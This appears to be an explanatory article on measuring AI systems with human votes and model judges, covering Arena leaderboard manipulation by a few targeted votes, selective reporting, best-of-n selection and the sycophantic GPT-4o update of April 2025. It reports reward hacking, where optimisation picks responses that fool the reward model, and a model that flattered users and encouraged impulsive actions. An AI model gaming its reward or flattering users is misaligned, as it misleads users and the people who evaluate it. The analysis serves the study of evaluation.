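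The Bradley–Terry formula gives upsets this much influence. If the formula gives a system a probability p of winning a comparison, a win pulls its score up in proportion to 1 − p, and a loss pulls it down in proportion to p. If the runner-up had a 95% chance against each of the weak systems, one loss to them pulled its score down as much as 19 wins pulled it up.

Rankings from MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, were much more stable. Changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Replacing human voters with language-model judges did not consistently make rankings more or less stable.

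In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) also reversed votes, and three reversals changed the leader in the same Arena data. Their search needed five removals to change the leader and the earlier one needed two, so neither method necessarily finds the smallest set. Thirty random changes hardly affected the ranking. On average, it took about 13 times as many targeted changes to put one system ahead of another by more than their margins of error as to put it ahead at all.

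All these results concern ranks, which can change even when win rates barely do. If two of A's 600 wins disappear, its win rate falls from 60% to 59.9%, and a logit shift barely changes. But if a developer labels every pair of responses in favor of the higher-ranked system, two votes can reverse all the labels when the systems are closely matched.

A win rate for one pair of systems is easier to manipulate if it is based on few votes. The 57,477 votes cover 64 systems, an average of 29 votes for each of the 2,016 possible pairs. If A and B had split 30 votes evenly, 15 fake votes for A would raise its win rate to 67%. Correcting an accurate judge to match that win rate would add 0.69 points to every response by A. Random pairing makes this attack slow, because a given pair would come up only about once in 2,000 comparisons.

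### Sampling error and selective reporting

Even an honest, well-designed vote has sampling error. With 500 independent votes and a win rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.043

or about four percentage points. If a judge puts A's win rate at 63%, the gap of three points could easily be chance, so it isn't a reason to change any labels. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,300 votes, and reducing it to one point would take about 9,200.

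This margin covers only sampling error in the human votes. If the judge's 63% comes from a different set of 500 prompts, it has sampling error too, and the margin for the difference between the two win rates is about six points.

Votes from the same person may not be independent either. If 100 people each compare A and B on five prompts, a correlation of 0.1 between one person's votes raises the margin of error from 4.3 to 5.1 points. Repeat voting is common on Arena (formerly LMArena). The site's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that about 30% of votes came after another vote in the same session, and one session had 118 votes.

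A developer who checks many win rates will also find some large gaps by chance. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and even a perfect judge's win rate would differ from the human win rate by more than the 95% margin in about two of them.

Choosing which results to publish turns sampling error into bias. Suppose a company tests ten variants of a system against B, with 500 votes for each, and all ten are exactly as good as B. The highest win rate will be about 53.4% on average, even though every variant's true rate is 50%.

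In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) showed that Arena had let a few companies test several variants privately and publish only the best one's score. In their simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to turn an even match into a 64% win rate on the usual scale for such ratings. They also submitted several variants to Arena themselves and found that selecting the best result could raise the published score even when the variants were identical.

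Arena replied that the 100 points depended on how much the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to a win rate of 51.6%. A rough calculation gives a similar figure of about 14 points for the average amount by which the top scorer would be overrated if 50 equally good variants each got 3,000 votes. The bias disappears as new votes arrive, because they don't favour the variant that scored high by chance in the first test.

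If the variants also differ in quality, part of the best one's lead is real. According to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still lets companies test several variants, but it marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also publishes the best and worst rank each system could have, given the margins of error. A developer using the scores to correct labels would need to allow for the same uncertainty.

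### When the prompts or opponents change

A precise and unbiased win rate can still be wrong for a different set of prompts. In the earlier example, people prefer A on 90% of coding prompts and 30% of chat prompts, so A wins 60% overall when half the prompts are coding. If only 30% are coding, the win rate is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%

B is now the better system overall, although people's preferences on each type of prompt are unchanged. The order reverses when coding falls below a third of the prompts.

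A developer who still uses the old 60% can correct a judge that is accurate or fail to correct one that isn't. An accurate judge will average 48% on the new mix, and correcting it to 60% would wrongly add about half a point to the score of every response by A. The judge from the earlier example, which prefers A on 95% of coding prompts and 45% of chat prompts, will average exactly 60% on the new mix, so it will seem to need no correction even though it overstates A's win rate by 12 percentage points.

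If the developer knows the win rates for each type of prompt, they can reweight them to fit the new mix. This works only if the coding and chat prompts stay the same in other ways. If the coding prompts get harder, for instance, A's 90% win rate on them might change.

Arena's mix of votes changed in 2026. Arena had begun turning 10% of single-system chat sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen systems, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that votes from these comparisons began to count in May. The prompts were longer and harder, more often involved coding, and followed earlier turns of conversation.

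The new votes were also biased towards the response on the left and towards systems made by the same company as the system the voter had been talking to. Arena added both effects to its Bradley–Terry formula, much as Li and colleagues had added style. The adjustments remove the estimated biases, but the scores are still based on a different mix of prompts from before.

A system's average win rate also depends on its opponents. A system that beats weak opponents 80% of the time and strong ones 40% of the time wins 60% overall if half its opponents are strong, but 50% if three-quarters are. The Bradley–Terry formula is supposed to adjust for this, so removing one system should not change the order of the others, apart from chance. But when Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential system from the 57,477 Arena votes, along with the 6% of votes that involved it, 28 other systems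 changed rank, one by ten places. Close scores and the loss of votes must explain some of these changes, but the formula may also fit some pairs of systems poorly.

### Choosing the highest-scoring response

Optimisation changes the population too, because it favours the responses the reward model scores highest. Suppose 5% of the responses that A might write to a prompt are bad, perhaps because they confidently cite invented sources, and the reward model scores them above all of A's good responses. If B never writes such responses, this fault inflates A's win rate by at most five points, about the margin of error with 500 votes. On random pairs of A's own responses, the reward model would still score the better one higher about 90% of the time.

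Now suppose the developer generates n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection. The chance that at least one of these responses is bad is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 96% when n is 64. Because the bad responses score highest, the developer keeps a bad response on 96% of prompts.

The table shows how often the chosen response would beat a single random response from A. It assumes that the reward model ranks the good responses correctly and that people prefer every good response to every bad one.

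| Responses generated | Chosen response is bad | Win rate according to the reward model | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 19% | 80% | 66% |
| 16 | 56% | 94% | 43% |
| 64 | 96% | 98% | 6% |

Choosing the best of four responses is a clear improvement over choosing at random, but by 16 it is worse than random. The reward model's own win rate keeps rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. A new human win rate measured on the chosen responses would reveal the decline, but the original, measured on ordinary responses, would not.

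Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that selection can nevertheless work very well if the developer chooses n carefully. They let ε be the chance that the reward model and the true preferences disagree about two random responses, which is about 0.1 in the example. They then compare best-of-n with any better system the developer might hope to match. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall in win rate is at most

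n ε log(1/ε) + (a penalty for generating too few responses)

The first term grows with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. The second shrinks with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response as good as the better system's. Sriraman and Block prove that, in the worst case, no other method that only generates and scores responses can do much better than best-of-n with the right n.

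They also propose a variant that remains safe as n, the number of responses, grows. Instead of keeping the highest-scoring response, the developer picks one at random from the top 1/M. In the example, picking from the top 16 of 64 responses would give a true win rate of about 72%, better than best-of-n achieves for any n. But about a fifth of the chosen responses would still be bad, since the bad 5% always fall within the top 25%.

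Both results concern win rates. In earlier work, Block and other researchers measured the average true reward instead and found that best-of-n was not optimal. In their experiments, however, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly matched or beat the more complicated method they recommended. The choice of measure matters when a few responses are disastrous. If 1% of a system's answers contain dangerous medical advice, those answers lower its win rate by at most one percentage point, the same as if they were only slightly worse than the alternative. They could lower the average reward by much more.

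Unlike training, best-of-n selection can make a response at most n times as likely as before, a bound that Sriraman and Block use in their proof. A fault that appears in one response in a million can therefore appear in at most 64 in a million after best-of-64 selection. Training can make the same fault common, unless the developer penalises the system for moving too far from its original behaviour. The headings and repetitive adverts described earlier came from training of this kind.

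### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes responses that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. This was an early assessment, and the company published no figures on how much each change contributed.

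Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users also seemed to like the new version, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The hands-on testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured it.

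OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In the later account, it promised to test specifically for sycophancy before releases and to add a trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

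The A/B test may well have measured users' reactions correctly, but the test and the new reward both relied on users' immediate approval. The test was therefore a weak check on whether training had pushed the model too far towards winning that approval. The testers' impressions were more useful here because the testers read the responses and compared them with how OpenAI wanted the model to behave.

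## Adding individual labels to an aggregate

The two win rates in the running example are consistent with anywhere from 300 to 900 correct verdicts by the judge. But they leave only one number unknown, and a small random sample of individual labels is enough to estimate it.

### Two hundred labels complete the table

Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 pairs, chosen at random, and agree with the judge on 150, or 75%. The margin of error is about six percentage points. The earlier formula for agreement then gives a, the share of prompts on which people and the judge both prefer A:

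a = (0.75 − 1 + 0.60 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.525

The other three cells follow by subtraction.

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 52.5% | 7.5% | 60% |
| People prefer B | 17.5% | 22.5% | 40% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

The judge is wrong on 17.5 of every 70 verdicts for A and 7.5 of every 30 verdicts for B, a 25% error rate for both. Knowing the totals makes the estimates of these rates more precise. With the 200 labels alone, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points for A verdicts and eleven for B verdicts. Adding the totals reduces these margins to about four and ten points.

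The table still doesn't show which of the 800 unlabelled verdicts are wrong. For someone who knows only the judge's verdict, the best available label is a soft one, which gives a 75% chance that people prefer A where the judge does and a 25% chance where it doesn't. These labels average 60%, as they should. Changing the verdicts themselves to match the human total could make them less accurate. If a developer picked 100 of the judge's verdicts for A at random and changed them to B, about 75 correct verdicts would become wrong and about 25 wrong ones would become correct, so the number of correct verdicts would fall from 750 to about 700.

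A logit shift instead changes the verdicts for A about which the judge was least confident. This improves the labels only if people prefer B on more than half of those prompts, and the developer can check this by labelling some of them. For example, if people prefer B on 35 out of 50 labelled prompts, the shift is an improvement.

### Sampling individuals within groups

Epidemiologists often have disease totals for areas but few individual records. Wakefield (2007), in *Ecologic Studies Revisited*, argues that adding individual-level information is the only way to overcome ecological bias without untestable assumptions. Haneuse and Wakefield (2006), in *Hierarchical Models for Combining Ecological and Case-control Data*, explain that the individual records make the relationship identifiable and the group totals make the estimate more precise.

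Their example is infant mortality in the 100 counties of North Carolina. They had every birth record but pretended to have only each county's totals for deaths, minority infants and teenage mothers. They then added back the records of 20 infants per county, usually ten who had died and ten who had survived. Another design used 100 records from each of the nine counties with at least 100 deaths, and none from the rest. In both designs, the method considers every individual-level table that fits a county's totals and gives more weight to tables that make the sampled records likely.

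Haneuse and Wakefield note that if the sample already includes every death, records of survivors add nothing, because the totals supply the rest. The same is true of the judge. Labelling all 300 of its verdicts for B would complete the table exactly, without a single label on its 700 verdicts for A. If e is the share of verdicts for B that are wrong, then

agreement = 0.9 − 0.6e

With 200 labels taken only from the verdicts for B, the margin of error for overall agreement falls from about six points to less than four.

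A study of HIV treatment in Malawi shows how much the choice of sample can matter. *Strategies for monitoring and evaluation of resource-limited national antiretroviral therapy programs* (Haneuse, Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues, 2015) used records of about 82,900 patients to compare private and public clinics. A patient had a bad outcome if they died, stopped treatment or lost contact with the clinic within six months. The table gives the odds of a bad outcome at private clinics divided by the odds at public clinics, for patients who registered in 2005.

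| Data | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All patient records | 0.31 | 0.20 to 0.48 |
| Clinic totals only | 1.08 | 0.99 to 1.19 |
| 5,000 records, sampled by outcome | 0.39 | 0.13 to 1.14 |
| 5,000 records, sampled by outcome, clinic type and year | 0.31 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

The result from clinic totals is puzzling because the same totals give a rate of bad outcomes in 2005 of 8% for private clinics and 23% for public ones. The error may have arisen because the regression used clinic averages to adjust for patients' age, sex and stage of illness.

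Only 22 patients who registered at private clinics in 2005 had a bad outcome. The last design includes all 22, while a sample of 2,500 patients with bad outcomes, drawn without regard to clinic, would include about three of them. The clinic totals were good enough to locate these rare and informative patients, even though the regression based on those totals gave the wrong answer.

A developer could use the judge's verdicts and the prompt types in the same way to decide which pairs people should label. The developer would then need to weight the labels before averaging them. If a chat prompt is four times as likely to get a label as a coding prompt, each coding label has to count four times as much as each chat label.

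The samples don't have to be large. *Design Issues in Small-Area Studies of Environment and Health* mentions proposals ranging from 10–50 people to 100–150.

### Correcting an average with a few labels

A new system has no published human win rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, describe how to estimate one from many machine judgments and a few human labels:

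estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled pairs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled pairs

Suppose the judge picks A on 70% of 10,000 unlabelled prompts. On another 200 prompts with human labels, it picks A on 72% and people prefer A on 62%. The judge overstates A's win rate by ten points on the labelled prompts, so the corrected estimate is 70% minus ten points, or 60%.

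The method gives valid confidence intervals however bad the judge is, provided the labelled prompts are a random sample of the same population. If the two sets differ in known ways, reweighting can sometimes compensate. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on problems from several sciences, and found that treating a model's predictions as the truth gave a confidence interval that missed the right answer every time. The number of labels saved varied a lot. Showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels instead of 449, while a question about gene expression took 764 instead of 900.

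The correction applies only to the average. Subtracting ten points from the judge's win rate changes none of its verdicts, and a quarter of them are still wrong. The only better training labels a developer gets from this method are the 200 that people supplied.

With this judge, even the corrected estimate of the average is no more precise than the average of the 200 labels. A human label has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The judge and people disagree on 25% of pairs, with a net difference of ten percentage points, so the difference between their labels also has variance 0.25 − 0.10² = 0.24.

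A weaker correction does better:

estimate = human average on the labelled pairs + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled pairs − judge's average on the labelled pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about one half, which gives an estimate of 62% + ½(70% − 72%) = 61%. This estimate is about as precise as an average of 255 human labels, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 55 more human labels would.

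### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no method can do much better without further assumptions. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, then for any unbiased estimate

effective number of labels ≤ (actual number of labels) / (1 − ρ²)

This limit holds no matter how many verdicts the judge gives. In the running example, ρ² is about 0.22, so 200 labels can be worth at most 256. For a judge with a kappa of 0.22, the median in Han and Kim's study, ρ² would be 0.05 and 200 labels would be worth about 210.

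Their main result limits how much a judge can help when it is no better at the task than the system it evaluates. If the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the system's own score, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten right ones. The judge agrees with the true labels 90% of the time, but half the answers it rejects are correct. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each label counts as 1.8 labels.

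High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If the judge instead accepted 90% of the answers at random, it would agree with the truth 82% of the time and its average would be exactly right, but ρ would be zero. The developer wouldn't know the average was right without enough labels to estimate it directly.

The factor of two fits win rates less well than test scores. A win rate depends on the rival, and when two systems are closely matched, a judge's agreement with people can easily be higher than either system's win rate. In the running example, the judge agrees with people 75% of the time, while A's win rate is 60%. The limit based on ρ still applies, and in this example it is much stricter than a factor of two.

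Dorner and colleagues also measured the limit on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, verdicts from leading models doubled the value of a label only when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-bench, the value nearly doubled for some systems but never fully doubled. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. Larger gains are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as it often is in mathematics.

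One way to need fewer labels is to assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every system. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate, and has a version that lets them vary between kinds of output. In the completed table, the judge chooses A on 87.5% of the prompts where people prefer A, and on 43.75% of the rest. If the same rates held for a new system C, and the judge gave C a 65% win rate against B, C's human win rate would be

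(0.65 − 0.4375) / (0.875 − 0.4375) = 49%

But if C's worse answers were slightly more persuasive, so that the judge chose them 50% of the time, the true figure would be 40%. Judges treat systems differently, so a few labels on C's responses would be a useful check.

### Modelling the gap between judge and people

Individual labels can also improve the judge's scores. Bridge, a method that Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, introduced, assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, but that the judge stretches the scale and reacts differently to features such as length. With two possible verdicts, the model is

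people's log-odds = (judge's log-odds − γx) / β + constant

Here x is a feature of the pair, such as the difference in length, γ is the extra weight the judge gives it, and β measures how much the judge exaggerates. A logit shift is the special case where β = 1 and γ = 0.

Suppose β is 2, the constant is zero, and γ is −0.5 for every 100 extra words in A's response, which means the judge gives less credit for length than people do. If the judge gives A a 90% chance and the responses are equally long, its log-odds of 2.20 become 1.10, or 75%. If A's response is 100 words longer, the log-odds become 1.35, or 79%. Two pairs with the same score from the judge can therefore get different predictions, which a logit shift with one constant can't produce.

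To fit the model, the developer extracts the judge's probabilities, either directly or by asking it many times, and then fits a logistic regression that predicts the human labels from them. Maia Polo and colleagues tried this with six judges and between 20 and 320 human labels, on rated responses and on comparisons from Arena. The method improved average accuracy and calibration even without any features, and adding features produced a further but smaller improvement. If the developer also knows the human win rate, they can use it to set the constant and need the labels only to estimate β and γ.

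With more labels, Maia Polo and colleagues also looked for features that people and judges value differently. After the model accounted for other features, all six judges gave longer responses lower scores than people did. Earlier work that compared whole systems had concluded that judges are biased towards long responses. Maia Polo and colleagues think the findings probably conflict because the analyses were done at different levels. They didn't vary length experimentally, so their estimates don't prove that length caused the difference. They also warn that omitting an important feature can distort the results.

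### What a single label can miss

If two people would agree with each other on only 75% of pairs, the judge in the completed table agrees with a person as often as another person would. Having two people label some of the same pairs would show whether this is the case.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing raters to give one answer can also lead developers to choose the wrong judge. A rater who thinks that "toxic" and "not toxic" both reasonably describe a comment has to pick one, and the judge may pick the other. In a test with five commercial models, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable answer. Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, because it corrects the judge towards the human labels even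 when those were forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

Repeated ratings have another use. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use them to forecast how much people will gain if a developer optimises a judge or reward model. They consider a gentle form of optimisation that makes high-scoring responses gradually more likely, and measure its strength, d, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution. For small d,

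gain in human ratings ≈ c₁√d + c₂d

The first coefficient, c₁, is √2 times the correlation between the scores and human quality, times the standard deviation of quality. The second, c₂, reflects the quality of responses with extreme scores, and a negative value means the gain is starting to level off. If the correlation is 0.5 and quality has a standard deviation of one point, c₁ is 0.71. At d = 0.10 the first term predicts a gain of 0.22 points, and a c₂ of −0.5 lowers this to 0.17. Two reward models with the same correlation can therefore produce different gains.

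Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the responses in several datasets and predicted the gain on the rest. For GPT-4o as a judge of summaries, the actual gain at d = 0.10 averaged 0.068 points. The forecast was off by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.017 using c₁ alone. A forecast that used the consistency of the human ratings but not their agreement with the judge's was off by 0.151, more than twice the gain. Some simpler curve fits to the same ratings worked equally well, so the ratings seem to matter more than the formula.

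The forecast covers only weak optimisation. For best-of-n selection, d is log n − (n − 1)/n if there are no tied scores. Even choosing the better of two responses gives a d of 0.19, above the 0.10 that Choi and colleagues treat as the limit of their tested range. In the earlier example, selection began to do harm between 4 and 16 responses, where d is between 0.64 and 1.84. When Choi and colleagues trained a model with DPO, the gain was about half what ideal reweighting would have given at the same d, although a second reward model, not people, measured it.

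### Where labels are worth most

Comparing pairs of responses from the same system provides information that win rates between systems don't. Suppose a reward model trained on copied labels has learned mainly to recognise A's style. A developer can ask people to compare two of A's responses to each of 100 prompts. If the reward model agrees with them on about 50 prompts, it has learned nothing useful about which of A's responses are better. Agreement on 65 would be clear evidence that it has learned something.

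The same test would show that the earlier length-based reward is flawed. On 50 pairs of the medium system's answers that differed in length by 100 words, the reward would agree with people only about 14 times.

Labels are also useful in groups of prompts where the correction is large or the bounds are wide. In the earlier split into coding and chat, most of the uncertainty was about chat. A random sample of 200 prompts would include about 100 chat prompts and measure agreement on chat to within about nine points. Using all 200 labels on chat would reduce the margin of error to about six points.

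If there are no separate human totals for coding and chat, the developer can use individual labels to test whether one constant suits both, by comparing how far the judge overstates A's win rate on each. In the earlier case, where the judge overrated A by 30 points on coding and underrated A by 10 on chat, a hundred labels of each type would easily reveal the difference.

The most important labels for a reward model that a developer plans to optimise are those on the responses it scores highest. In the best-of-n example, a random sample would contain few of the bad responses that the reward model overrated. But if the developer generated 16 responses to each of 50 prompts and asked people to compare the top-scoring response with a random one, the fault would be obvious, because people would prefer the top-scoring response about 21 times when the reward model predicted about 47.

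Concentrating on the top doesn't help if the scores that determine the top have uncorrected biases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested ways of finding the best items in a ranking with a limited number of comparisons. It reports that when the method ignored the judge's bias, choosing comparisons more cleverly raised the share of top items found only from 50% to 51%. Choosing comparisons more cleverly and also modeling the bias improved the results by more than the sum of the separate improvements.

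The comparison of top-scoring and random responses needs repeating as optimisation continues, because the top-scoring responses change. Fifty labels collected before training provide little evidence about kinds of response the system only learns to write later.
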